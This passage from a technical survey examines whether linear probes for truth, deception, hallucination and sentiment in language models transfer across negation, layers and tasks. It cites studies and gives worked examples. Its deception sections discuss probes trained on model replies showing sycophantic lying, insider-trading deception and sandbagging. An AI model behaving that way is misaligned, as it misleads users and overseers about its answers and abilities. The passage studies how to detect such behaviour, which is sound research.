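Other pairs reversed. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) quotes the published accuracies of the difference-of-means probe trained on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than". Accuracy was 0.07 in the 13B model, so flipping the probe's sign would have given 0.93. In the 70B model it was 0.55, barely better than guessing. Marks and Tegmark also plotted the activations with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance. The two datasets separated along opposite directions in the 13B model and along a common one in the 70B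 model, which they took as a sign that larger models represent more abstract concepts. The 0.55 accuracy suggests a weaker version of that claim, since a probe trained only on "larger than" evidently still picked up much besides the common direction.

The "likely" probes did well on translations, where true text is also probable text, and scored below chance on datasets where the two go in opposite directions. That makes it hard to hold that the truth probes detect nothing but probable text. (Marks and Tegmark also shifted activations along the probe directions to see whether the model's answers changed, which tests something different from transfer.)

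Adding a dataset's opposite to the training data raised average accuracy on the other datasets. For cities plus negated cities, most of the improvement came from higher accuracy on negated translations. For "larger than" plus "smaller than", the probes improved even though the other datasets contain no comparisons. Marks and Tegmark explain this with two features. One correlates with truth in both a dataset and its opposite. The other, such as a close association between the two things that a statement names, correlates with truth in the first and with falsehood in the second. For example, Beijing and China are closely associated, but "Beijing is in China" is true and "Beijing is not in China" is false. A probe trained on cities alone can pick up either feature, but one trained on both datasets can't rely on association, because it gives the wrong answer on half the data.

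Number comparisons may have a similar feature: which number is bigger. If the first is bigger, "x is larger than y" is true and "x is smaller than y" is false. Picking this up takes very little information. A classifier that saw only the wording scored 0.00 on the same transfer, according to *How High Is 0.6?*.

### The failure on negated statements

Shortly before these experiments, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested Azaria and Mitchell's (2023) truth classifier and concluded that it failed to generalise "in very basic ways". Azaria and Mitchell had trained it only on affirmative statements, meaning ones without a "not", and it did not generalise to negated ones. Levinstein and Herrmann's explanation was that it had learned something that correlates with truth in the training data but not elsewhere. The results came from a 30-billion-parameter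 LLaMA model, according to their LessWrong post *Still no lie detector for LLMs*.

Azaria and Mitchell's classifier was a small neural network, not a linear probe, so it did not fail because it was limited to a linear boundary. A more flexible classifier has even more ways to fit a feature that works only on the training datasets.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions how general the failure is, and suggests that it depends more on the language model than on the probe. For each of six topics, the paper trains a probe on affirmative statements and tests it on their negations, so the facts stay the same and only the syntax differs. It counts a transfer as successful if the AUROC is above 0.5. This threshold is lenient, and it groups a score of 0.49, which is near chance, with a score of 0.05, which is an almost complete reversal.

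### Two truth directions

Marks and Tegmark's results left open whether a model has one truth direction for all statements or separate ones for affirmative and negated statements. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) proposed two directions, each relevant to both kinds of statement. The general truth direction, *t*_G, points from false to true for both kinds. Along the other, *t*_P, true affirmative statements lie further than false ones, but the order is reversed for negated statements.

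They took six topics, including cities, translations, chemical symbols and inventors, and inserted "not" to get a negated version of each. They recorded activations at the last token in layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, and approximated each activation by

*a* ≈ μ + τ*t*_G + τ*p* *t*_P

Here μ is the mean activation of the statement's dataset, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Ordinary least squares estimates the two directions, *t*_G and *t*_P. The gap between the true and false means is 2(*t*_G + *t*_P) for affirmative statements and 2(*t*_G − *t*_P) for negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative statements finds a mixture of *t*_G and *t*_P, and the *t*_P part shifts its score in the wrong direction on negated statements.

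Bürger and colleagues then fitted the directions on five topics and tested them on the sixth. The AUROC along *t*_G was close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements, while along *t*_P it was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. A logistic probe trained on both kinds of statement did about as well as *t*_G, so the benefit of training on both does not depend on their fitting method.

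Part of the two-dimensional result is guaranteed, because the class gaps for affirmative and negated statements are two vectors, and any two vectors lie in a common plane and can be written as the sum and difference of two others. The empirical findings are that a single pair of directions fits six topics, including one left out of the fitting, and that other kinds of sentence need no third direction.

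To check for a third direction, Bürger and colleagues averaged the activations for the true statements and for the false statements in each dataset, then ran principal component analysis on the averages. With affirmative statements alone, one component explained about 60% of the variance. With negated statements added, the first two components together explained more than 60% and nearly matched *t*_G and *t*_P (cosines of 0.98 and 0.97). Adding statements joined by "and" or "or" and German translations produced no further large component. However, the two components account for only about 10% of the variance in the raw activations, and some truth-related features are specific to a topic. After they removed the plane spanned by *t*_G and *t*_P from the training activations, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. They claim only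 that the truth subspace has at least two dimensions.

Their account does not explain the number comparisons very well. In LLaMA3-8B, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separate along *t*_G and not along *t*_P, so the model seems to represent neither kind as negated. If the probes in LLaMA-2-13B reverse because of which number is bigger, that is a different sign-flipping feature from *t*_P, and other pairs of opposites may have their own sign-flipping features.

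Affirmative and negated statements also lie at somewhat different positions along *t*_G, so a single threshold doesn't suit both. Bürger and colleagues therefore built a classifier that also uses a direction pointing from negated to affirmative statements. It reached 94% accuracy on topics left out of training, close to logistic regression's 95%. However, it misclassified about 200 statements about cities, all of them false, even though *t*_G separates the cities data with an AUROC of 1.0.

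### The account in numbers

Suppose activations have two entries, the first for truth and the second for the sign-flipping feature, and the noise within each class has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The gap between the true and false means is (2, 3) for affirmative statements and (2, −3) for negated ones, and each dataset has its own mean subtracted.

With equal noise in every direction, the best probe points along the class gap, so a probe trained on affirmative statements has the direction (2, 3). At home its SNR is the length of the gap, √13 or 3.61, which gives an AUROC of 0.99. On negated statements the classes differ along the probe by

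(2 × 2 + 3 × (−3)) / √13 = −5 / 3.61 = −1.39

which gives an AUROC of 0.16. Truth contributes +4 to the top of the fraction and the sign-flipping feature contributes −9, so the second wins. The cosine between the two class gaps is −0.38, and since the noise is round here, it gives the share of the separation that survives, including its sign.

A probe trained on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements sees an average gap of (2, 0), because the +3 and the −3 cancel. Within each class, affirmative and negated statements differ in the second entry, which looks like extra noise there. The probe's direction is therefore (1, 0), with an SNR of 2 and an AUROC of 0.92 on both kinds of statement. This AUROC is lower than the affirmative probe's 0.99 on affirmative statements, but much higher than that probe's AUROC on negated ones. A classifier that first detected negation could use both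 entries and reach 0.99 on each kind. Bürger and colleagues noticed something similar in Gemma-7B, where using *t*_P as well as *t*_G would have classified statements much more accurately.

Transfer depends on the relative size of the gap's two entries. If the gap is (*g*, *f*) for affirmative statements and (*g*, −*f*) for negated ones, the transferred probe's SNR is (*g*² − *f*²) / √(*g*² + *f*²). The table below keeps the gap's length at 3.61 and changes only how much of it comes from truth.

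| Truth gap *g* | Sign-flipping gap *f* | Affirmative probe at home | Affirmative probe on negations | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.61 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.92 |
| 2.55 | 2.55 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| 3.61 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The home score is the same in every row, while the score on negations runs from almost 0 to almost 1.

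### The layer sweep

A pattern like the one in this table seems to appear across the layers of a single model. Marks and Tegmark had already seen signs of it in LLaMA-2-13B. The directions separating true from false statements in the cities and negated cities datasets were opposite in early layers, roughly perpendicular around layer 12, and aligned in later layers.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a logistic probe on cities statements at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested each probe at its own layer on negated cities statements. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on held-out cities statements. On negated statements, however, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, so they ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. Probes from the middle layers transferred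 well to negated statements, and by layer 25 they also transferred well to pairs of statements joined by "and".

They also measured how much of the truth-related variance each of the two directions from Bürger and colleagues explained. At layer 7, *t*_P explained about 38% and *t*_G about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%. By layer 16, *t*_G explained more than *t*_P, whose share was shrinking. These shares can't be used as SNRs in the toy table because they don't account for the noise along each direction, but they follow the same order. The early layers resemble the table's top row, layer 12 its middle row and the later layers the rows below.

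Layer 12 is also the layer that Bürger and colleagues studied in the closely related LLaMA3-8B. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace reflects a transitional stage in the model's processing and is not a universal property of truth directions. This seems right about the subspace. Bürger and colleagues found the same subspace in other models, including LLaMA2-13B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, but they looked at one layer in each, between 13 and 16 for these three, so they may have found the same transitional stage several times. However, *t*_G was already a good truth direction at layer 12, and nothing in the layer sweep counts against it.

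Taken literally, Poulis and colleagues' claim that the early probes primarily capture sentence polarity (whether the sentence contains a negation) can't explain these scores, because every statement in the cities data is affirmative, whether true or false. Marks and Tegmark's "close association", a feature for whether the city and the country belong together, would produce a score near 1 on cities and near 0 on negated cities. The early layers may compute this feature before the effect of "not" has reached the last token. This explanation fits the scores, but none of these experiments isolates the feature directly.

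### Why high home accuracy gave no warning

In the cities data, a statement is true exactly when its city and country match. A probe that detects truth, one that detects the match, and one that detects any mixture of the two all classify the statements correctly, so training on these labels could produce any of them. Testing on held-out statements from the same dataset can't distinguish them either, because the two features coincide there too. At layer 4, a probe can therefore be almost perfect on new cities and still fail on negated statements.

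Testing a truth probe on other topics is not enough if the new statements are also affirmative. Bürger and colleagues found that a direction trained on affirmative statements about cities also worked on affirmative statements about varied scientific facts. That result shows that the direction generalises across subjects, but not whether it works on negated statements. A transfer test can expose a confounding feature only if the feature's relation to the label changes between the source and the target.

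The usual ways of choosing a layer don't distinguish *t*_G from *t*_P. Bürger and colleagues chose the layer where the variance between true and false statements was largest relative to the variance within each group. Both directions add to that ratio, so either one can make it high. Poulis and colleagues found that the ratio peaked at different layers for different tasks, and they recommend probing all layers instead.

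### What a reversed score reveals

A transferred probe with an AUROC of 0.16 shows that the target activations contain linear information about the label, even without a probe trained on the target. An AUROC of 0.5 is inconclusive, because the target may contain no linear information, the information may lie in a direction that the probe misses, or two strong features may cancel along the probe. The features cancel in the middle row of the table, where the probe trained on both kinds of statement reaches 0.96 while the transferred probe is at chance.

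If the score on negations rises from near 0 at layer 10 to near 1 in later layers, it has to pass through values around 0.5 on the way. A researcher who tested only a layer in that stretch would see no clear relation between the probe's output and the truth of negated statements, even though the relation is strongly negative in earlier layers and strongly positive in later ones. The 0.55 for transfer from "larger than" to "smaller than" in LLaMA-2-70B could be an example.

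When a probe reverses, it must have picked up a feature that goes with the positive class in the source dataset and the negative class in the target. Comparing the two datasets usually suggests candidates for that feature. Cities and negated cities differ only in the word "not", which leaves few candidates. Training on both datasets may fix the reversal, because the feature then no longer predicts the label. Ying and colleagues cite Bürger and colleagues' result to make the more general point that poor transfer between two datasets doesn't rule out a direction that works on both.

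Random directions sometimes give reversed scores too, but that does not easily explain an AUROC of about 0 at seven consecutive layers. The seven results are not independent tests, though, because neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream.

Flipping the probe's sign does not fix it for real text, which mixes affirmative and negated statements, because the flipped probe would get the affirmative ones wrong. A mixed test set also hides the reversal. In the worked example, with equal numbers of both kinds and each dataset centred, the probe trained on affirmative statements scores 0.68 overall. That looks like ordinary weak transfer, but the probe is nearly perfect on the affirmative half and ranks the negated half mostly backwards.

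## Truth and deception probes across tasks

The cities and negated cities datasets differ by one word, yet probes from early layers reversed between them. Two tasks usually differ much more, but a useful truth probe would still have to transfer between them. For example, a probe trained on trivia answers would also have to detect wrong arithmetic, or lies that a model tells to please a user.

Early probes transferred poorly between tasks. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) trained probes to detect hallucinations, which are claims that a model makes up, in tasks where the model had to base its text on a given source. The probes generalised poorly to tasks missing from their training data. They offered two explanations. Each probe may have overfitted to quirks of its own training tasks, in which case training on many tasks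 might find a common signal, or there may be no common signal. Researchers have since argued for both explanations.

### The case for many truth directions

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes on several question-answering datasets and tested each probe on the others. They reported each transfer score both as a plain AUROC and as the difference from a method that uses only the model's output probabilities. The difference matters because a model may be less confident when it is wrong, whatever the task, so a probe that detects only confidence could score above 0.5 on a new dataset without finding a truth direction. Azizian and colleagues, discussed next, count these results as a failure to generalise. The transfer patterns also differed between models, which Orgad and colleagues took as a sign that models may encode truthfulness in different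 ways. Their matrices contain only transfer scores, so these can't be compared with cosine similarities between the probe directions.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, measured both. They used seven tasks:

- general-knowledge questions (Natural Questions and SimpleQA)
- reading comprehension on general topics (TriviaQA and SQuAD)
- biology questions (BioASQ)
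- arithmetic problems, some simple (SVAMP) and some harder (GSM8K)

The model answered each question, and a second language model judged the answer against a reference. A logistic probe predicted that judgment from the first model's activation at the end of its answer. The main results come from the last layer of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. Results were similar at an earlier layer and in two other models.

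Probes for TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA worked on one another's data, but the biology and arithmetic probes mostly did not transfer. Most cosines between probes were below 0.5. The highest, above 0.7, was between the TriviaQA and Natural Questions probes, which transferred well to each other. A pair's cosine had a correlation of 0.59 with how close the transferred probe came to matching one trained on the target task, so cosine explained about 35% of the variance. Azizian and colleagues give a p-value of 0.00004, but that is roughly what 42 independent points would produce, and seven tasks have only 21 distinct cosines.

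"Orthogonal" is a strong word for these angles, since even a cosine of 0.3 is far above what random directions produce.

Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, using a penalty that sets most weights to zero, and these were about as accurate as the ordinary probes. For most pairs of tasks, the entries used by the two sparse probes overlapped by less than 15%, though the overlap was above 30% for pairs such as TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Low overlap is limited evidence that different tasks use different features. When several activation entries carry nearly the same information, a sparsity penalty selects among them more or less arbitrarily, so two probes can use different entries to detect the same feature. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, sparse probes ranked the entries on five overlapping portions of the same data, and the top-20 lists had only four entries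 in common.

In a two-dimensional map of the activations, most tasks form separate clusters, and right and wrong answers differ much less than the tasks do. Azizian and colleagues think this probably explains the failed transfer. But a shift between tasks can only make the probe's threshold wrong, and AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so the low AUROCs need another explanation.

The experiments with several training tasks are harder to dismiss. Probes trained on six tasks did substantially worse on a seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. Azizian and colleagues then built a probe for the seventh task as a weighted sum of the other six probes, with the weights fitted on the seventh task's labels. It also did worse than the probe trained on the seventh task. A more flexible classifier, with 16 small neural networks and a switch that chooses between them, did no better than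 a linear probe trained on the same six tasks, even when its settings were tuned on the seventh.

A single probe trained on all seven tasks was only slightly worse than the seven specialised probes, and the sum of the seven specialised weight vectors worked about as well. The second result doesn't show that the probes are orthogonal. Azizian and colleagues take it as evidence that they are, because overlapping probes would interfere with one another when added, but if all seven pointed the same way, their sum would point that way too, with no loss in performance.

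To measure the practical effect of the poor transfer, they trained probes on six tasks and used them to choose which answers to endorse on the seventh, aiming to endorse at most 30% of the wrong ones. With the default threshold, the probes endorsed 34% of wrong answers on average and at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. A calibration method designed for several tasks cut the average to 9%, but it also reduced the share of correct answers endorsed from 52% to 24%.

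### The case for one direction that needs varied data

A year earlier, in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested the more hopeful explanation that probes fail because their training data are too narrow. They first trained a logistic probe only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The probe was 82% accurate on held-out TruthfulQA questions but averaged 54% on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%. Asking the model whether an answer was correct gave 63% accuracy on TruthfulQA and the same average on the other eight.

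They then trained on 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task and tested on the same eight datasets, which come from three other kinds of task (short-answer questions, summarisation and sentence completion). In LLaMA-2-7B-chat, the logistic probe reached 69% and the difference-of-means probe 70%, compared with 65% for asking the model. A logistic probe whose training data also included the test datasets reached 79%, so the cross-task probes had about two thirds of its margin over guessing. Accuracy generally rose with the number of training datasets, but ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800.

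This is decent evidence for a shared direction, with two reservations. The first is that Liu and colleagues probed the outputs of selected attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens), joined into one long vector, because probes on the residual stream scored at least three points lower. A single hyperplane fitted to that vector can combine features from several places in the model.

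Second, GPT-4-turbo wrote many of the false answers in both the training and test tasks, so a probe could pick up the style of machine-written falsehoods, and that style would transfer. This can't be the whole explanation, because the sentence-completion tasks take their false answers from the wrong options in existing multiple-choice datasets. On those tasks, the difference-of-means probe still averaged 68%, against 59% for asking the model.

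Another 2024 comparison, on Llama-2-13B-chat, covered about 1,500 probes from eight fitting methods, 18 datasets and ten layers. From layer 13 onwards, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80% of the accuracy achievable by training a probe on the test data. The best probe, which was trained on topic classification, recovered 93% on average. These percentages somewhat overstate how well the probes transfer, because they are shares of total accuracy, not of the margin over guessing. For example, a probe that recovers 80% of an achievable accuracy of 90% is right 72% of the time.

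Neither comparison rests on angles between probes, so cosine and transfer had no chance to disagree.

### Five kinds of truth and two unusual kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues argued in February 2026 that both camps could be right. Their truthfulness spectrum hypothesis is that a model has some directions that track truth in every domain, some that track it in a single domain, and others in between. A probe trained on one domain would find a mixture of them. To test this, they wrote matched datasets for five kinds of truth.

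| Kind of truth | Example of a true or acceptable item | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides. | about 1,200 |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level. | about 1,200 |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, A implies C. | about 1,200 |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor. | about 1,200 |
| Ethical | Telling a jury the correct information | about 4,000 |

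Gemini 3 Pro wrote the first four sets by producing true claims and then turning each into a false one, either by inserting "not" or by changing a number or name. Ying and colleagues removed poor examples by hand. In the ethical set, which comes from an existing dataset, the model's reply calls an action wrong or not wrong.

The two lying datasets are less conventional. For the sycophantic one, Ying and colleagues first asked the model multiple-choice science questions with no context. They then asked again as a user who claimed to be an expert and stated an answer. If the model switched from its original answer to the user's, they counted the reply as a lie. Each lie has a matching honest case with the same question and the same invented expert, who now favours the model's original answer. Llama 3.3 70B switched to the user's answer in about 8.5% of cases.

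In the expectation-inverted dataset described earlier, a true statement counts as the lie. Three other benchmarks from earlier work contain the model's own replies in scenarios that encourage it to lie: insider trading, role-playing, and sandbagging (underperforming on purpose).

Every probe scored above 0.95 on its own domain. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth transferred well to the other four and to some of the three benchmarks, but scored around 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies. Probes trained on those lies also transferred poorly in the other direction, with the scores given earlier of 0.60 (sycophancy) and 0.28 (expectation-inverted). The pattern was similar in Llama 3.1 8B.

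Two features of the design probably help probes transfer among the five kinds of truth. First, Ying and colleagues chose the layer, fitting method, token average and penalty that gave the best average transfer among these five, without using any lying data. Second, Gemini made some false claims by inserting "not" into true ones, so the word is a sign of falsehood in all four generated datasets, and a probe that partly detects negation would transfer among them. Negation can't explain all of the transfer, because a reply containing "not" in the ethical set can be right or wrong.

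In the expectation-inverted data, each true statement counts as a lie, so a probe that tracked only literal truth would score near 0. A probe that tracked only whether the reply did what the user asked would score near 1, and a score around 0.55 fits neither kind of probe.

Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the domains together. On each domain, including the sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies, it did about as well as the best individual probe. A direction for literal truth alone would get the expectation-inverted labels backwards, so the joint probe's output depends on the instructions as well as the facts.

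Cosine and transfer disagreed in this study, except when Mahalanobis cosine similarity replaced the ordinary kind.

### Why failed transfer between pairs proves little

A probe is trained to separate the classes in its source task as well as possible, so it may not find a truth direction that the source shares with a second task. The case for many truth directions assumes, roughly, that the probe would find any such direction and therefore work on the second task.

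Suppose tasks A and B share a truth feature, with a gap of 2 between the class means and noise with a standard deviation of 1. Task A also has a feature of its own, perhaps the style of its wrong answers, with a gap of 6 and the same noise. The best probe for A has weights (2, 6), and its AUROC on A is practically 1. On B the second feature has no class gap, and suppose it varies with a standard deviation of 5. The SNR of A's probe on B is then

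(2 × 2) / √(2² × 1² + 6² × 5²) = 4 / 30.1 = 0.13

which gives an AUROC of 0.54. The pair looks like a clear failure. Yet the direction (1, 0) scores 0.92 on both tasks. An LDA probe trained on equal numbers of examples from each task gets weights of about (2, 0.2), because the second feature now looks mostly like noise, and it scores 0.97 on A and 0.90 on B.

Bürger and colleagues' negation result is a special case in which the extra feature switches sign. Here, the feature only needs to be strong in the source and irrelevant in the target.

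However, a joint probe that works on every task doesn't prove that the tasks share a feature either. Suppose each of eight tasks has its own truth feature, with a gap of 8 in that task and no gap in the other seven, and all the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The eight probes are perpendicular, and each has an AUROC of 0.5 on the other seven tasks. Yet the sum of the eight probes has an SNR of 8 / √8 = 2.83 on every task, for an AUROC of 0.98.

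Ying and colleagues raise this possibility themselves when they discuss why their general direction worked poorly for changing the model's behaviour. It fits Azizian and colleagues' finding that a sum of seven probes did about as well as one probe trained on all seven tasks. In both studies, a single jointly trained probe nearly matched the specialised ones, but the two groups drew opposite conclusions from this.

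Testing on a task left out of training can distinguish the two cases. A probe trained on many tasks should work on a new one if the tasks share a feature, but a probe that combines eight unrelated features would score 0.5 on a ninth task. Ying and colleagues trained their joint probe on examples from every domain they tested, and they warn that new types of deception may evade even a detector trained on varied data. The other two studies tested on held-out data, and their results fall between the extremes. Azizian and colleagues found large losses after training on six tasks. Liu and colleagues found a moderate loss after training on 41 datasets, and accuracy kept rising as they added more. A shared component therefore probably exists, but it seems weak compared with the dataset-specific components.

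### Hallucination directions across three datasets

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* covers TruthfulQA and two datasets of dialogue replies, HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial, in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each dataset pairs a factual response with a hallucinated one, and the models only read them. Regularised logistic probes averaged 0.95 on the datasets they were trained on.

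The difference-of-means directions for different datasets had absolute cosines between 0.08 and 0.15. These are several times the 0.013 expected from random directions, but the directions were still close to perpendicular. Transfer was also weak. Cosine and transfer therefore agreed here, but the evidence is very limited, because the correlation of 0.86 between them, mentioned earlier, is based on only three different cosines, all in the same narrow range.

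With 500 labelled examples from the target dataset, Mistral-7B's probes averaged 0.70, compared with 0.93 for probes trained fully on the target. They recovered a little under half of the fully trained probes' margin over chance, although the paper describes adapting to a new dataset as rapid and sample-efficient.

A low cosine between datasets could mean that they contain different types of hallucination, or that each has its own quirks of format and wording. To decide between these explanations, the paper splits TruthfulQA into halves with different question categories and finds a cosine of about 0.85 between them. It takes this as support for the first explanation, because a single dataset contains similar types of hallucination. But the halves also have the same format and writing style, so the second explanation predicts a high cosine just as well.

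A small pilot in the paper's limitations section may matter more than this. The direction from TruthfulQA's prepared answers scored 0.477 on answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote, and the cosine between the difference-of-means directions from the two sets of answers was −0.095. Both sets were TruthfulQA data, and the main difference was who wrote the answers.

Studies in this dispute differ in whether the model wrote the text being probed. Azizian and colleagues label a model's own answers as right or wrong. Liu and colleagues have a model read statements it did not write, as do Ying and colleagues in their five truth datasets. A model's activations after it has made a mistake may differ from its activations after reading someone else's mistake. If so, some of the disagreement about "the truth direction" comes from using one name for two properties.

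### Deception probes in smaller models

Deception probes have a similar problem, sometimes in a more extreme form. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues released deception scenarios with replies written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Tests in 2026 ran these replies through five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and trained each logistic probe to separate honest from deceptive replies in one of three datasets (roleplaying, insider trading or sandbagging).

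The probes averaged between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out replies from their own dataset, depending on the model, and 0.468 over the 30 transfers to a different dataset. Probes trained on roleplaying and tested on sandbagging gave the most consistent result, which the transfer average obscures. They scored between 0.157 and 0.273 in all five models, with standard errors of at most 0.016. Flipping their signs would have raised these scores to between about 0.73 and 0.84. The other 25 transfers averaged about 0.52, and some of those also fell below 0.5.

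One possible explanation is that the datasets differ in format. The roleplaying replies are free-form dialogue, while the sandbagging replies are multiple-choice answers. Probes trained on sandbagging scored 0.99 or higher on that dataset even in the 1-billion-parameter model, and it seems unlikely that so small a model has a near-perfect representation of strategic underperformance. The probes may have found a shortcut in the format. The tests did not measure the angles between probes, and a consistent reversal would be hard to predict from angles without the sign of the cosine, which studies that report absolute cosines discard.

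Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, attributes the fragility of deception probes to narrow training data. Kumar studied Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. In both the 4-billion and 27-billion models, probes trained on text in varied styles reached an average AUROC of about 0.98 on styles missing from their training data. This supports the view that more varied training data fixes failures on the kinds of variation it includes. But a new style is a smaller change than a new kind of deception, so the result is weak evidence about whether probes transfer from roleplaying to sandbagging.

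### Keeping only the components that transfer

If a source-trained probe fails to transfer because it relies on features specific to the source, removing those features should help. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They trained on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' roleplaying data and tested on sandbagging and on two insider-trading datasets, Report and Confirm.

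They ran principal component analysis on the roleplaying activations at layer 15 and kept the 100 components with the most variance. They then built a subset of these one component at a time. At each step, they trained a probe on roleplaying data with each candidate component added, and kept the component that most improved AUROC on the target data. They stopped when no component added more than 0.001. They used target labels only to choose components, not to fit the probe's weights. They evaluated the result on target examples that were not used in the selection, so that chance gains would not inflate the score.

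The search needed only 8 to 15 components on average, and on the two harder targets it performed nearly as well as a probe trained on the target.

| Target | Ordinary source-trained probe | Components chosen by a language model | Components chosen with target labels | Target-trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, Report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 | 0.936 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 | 0.869 |

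On Confirm, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874 and the target-trained probe scored 0.950, so there was little to gain. Choosing the same number of components by variance alone worked on Confirm but fell far behind on the other two.

Probe weights did not reliably predict which components transfer. Ranking components by their weight in the source probe gave a probe no better than the ordinary one, so the source probe's most heavily weighted components are not the ones that transfer, as in the example of tasks A and B. Ranking them by their weight in a target-trained probe gave a probe that did well on Report, did worse than the search on Confirm, and scored below chance on sandbagging. A component can separate the target's classes strongly and still make the probe worse if the source data give it the wrong sign.

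The labelled search has a weakness as evidence for a shared deception direction. A component helps when its class gap has the same sign in the source and the target. Even if the two datasets had nothing in common, the signs would agree by chance for about half of the 100 components, and a search with access to target labels could find the useful ones among them. Some of the gain from 0.606 to 0.832 could come from this. Repeating the search with a source probe for an unrelated concept would show how much.

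The third column of the table avoids the problem because it uses no target data. Yoo and Skapars showed a language model the roleplaying examples that scored highest and lowest on each component, then asked it to describe the contrast and rate from 1 to 10 how well it would generalise. They kept the 19 components rated 6, the highest score given, in each of two runs. This closed 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the labelled search on Report, but only 25% on sandbagging. The Report result is the best evidence here that a probe trained on one kind of deception contains a transferable part that someone could find beforehand, though it comes from one model, one layer and one source dataset.

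Yoo and Skapars compared components rather than the angles between probes, so their study can't show whether cosine and transfer agree. Like the tests on smaller models, it measured transfer from roleplaying to sandbagging in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their ordinary probe scored 0.606 at layer 15 of 32, while the probe in the other test scored 0.157 at about layer 9 (27.5% of the model's depth). The choice of layer may explain the gap, though other settings may also have differed. Poulis and colleagues saw the same kind of change with negated statements, where probes from early layers reversed and probes from the middle layers did not.

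## Sentiment probes across fitting methods and datasets

Sentiment (whether a text is positive or negative) looks like an easier concept than truth or deception, because single words such as "terrible" often reveal it, while no single word marks a statement as false. If any concept has one direction that works everywhere, sentiment is a good candidate, and researchers claimed early on to have found one.

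### Toy film reviews in GPT-2

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) wrote prompts of the form "I thought this movie was [adjective], I [verb] it", followed by "Conclusion: This movie is". The adjective and verb were either both positive or both negative. They used 55 adjectives for fitting, 30 held-out adjectives for testing and eight verbs.

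They used five methods to look for a direction in the residual stream at the adjective. Two were difference of means and logistic regression. K-means and principal component analysis needed no labels. K-means splits the activations into two clusters and takes the vector between their centres, while principal component analysis takes the first component. The fifth method, distributed alignment search, trains a direction so that swapping the component along it between a positive and a negative prompt changes the model's next word.

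In the first layer of GPT2-small, the cosines between the five directions ranged from 0.726 to 0.991, while a random direction had a cosine of at most 0.024 with any of them. Tigges and colleagues concluded that all five were noisy approximations of one direction. But all five were fitted to the same few adjectives, so the cosines show only that the fitting method mattered little. The highest cosine, between logistic regression and difference of means, may be partly a result of how logistic regression is trained. When training starts from zero weights and the classes are equally common, the first step points exactly along the difference of means, and a strong penalty on large weights keeps the final direction close to it.

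To test the directions on other text, they scored tokens from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, in the same layer. GPT-4 then classified each token in the top and bottom 0.1% of scores as positive, negative or neutral in context.

| Fitting method | Cosine with difference of means | Accuracy on web tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 1 | 80% |
| Logistic regression | 0.991 | 89% |
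| Principal component analysis | 0.946 | 81% |
| Distributed alignment search | 0.869 | 86% |
| K-means | 0.831 | 78% |

The two directions closest to each other, about 8 degrees apart, differ by nine points of accuracy. Some of that gap may be noise in GPT-4's grading, which the researchers checked only briefly. The accuracies also describe only the extreme tokens, and most tokens in the middle of the range were neutral.

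In a more standard transfer test in the appendix, Tigges and colleagues fitted each K-means direction on the adjectives at one layer, then tested it at the same layer on held-out adjectives, on the verbs, and on adverbs in a new template about a traveller walking somewhere. In GPT2-small, accuracy on the verbs was 100% from layer 1 to layer 11. On the adverbs it was 50% at layer 0, peaked at 84% at layer 6 and fell to 32% at the last layer. In GPT2-medium, adverb accuracy stayed at about 50% for most of the first eight layers, reached 95% at layer 11 and was back to 55% by layer 17. The percentages are consistent with test sets of about 12 verbs and 38 adverbs, so individual scores are rough. Still, the directions transferred well to another word in the same sentence but were at chance on a new sentence pattern in many layers.

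Negation affects sentiment much as it affects truth. Tigges and colleagues collected 27 phrases such as "Don't doubt it" and compared the sentiment score of the negated word at layers 1 and 10 of GPT2-small. The score changed sign in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on the fitting method. So "doubt" starts out negative, and later layers account for the "don't". An early-layer sentiment probe would probably get negated phrases backwards, like the early-layer truth probes of Poulis and colleagues.

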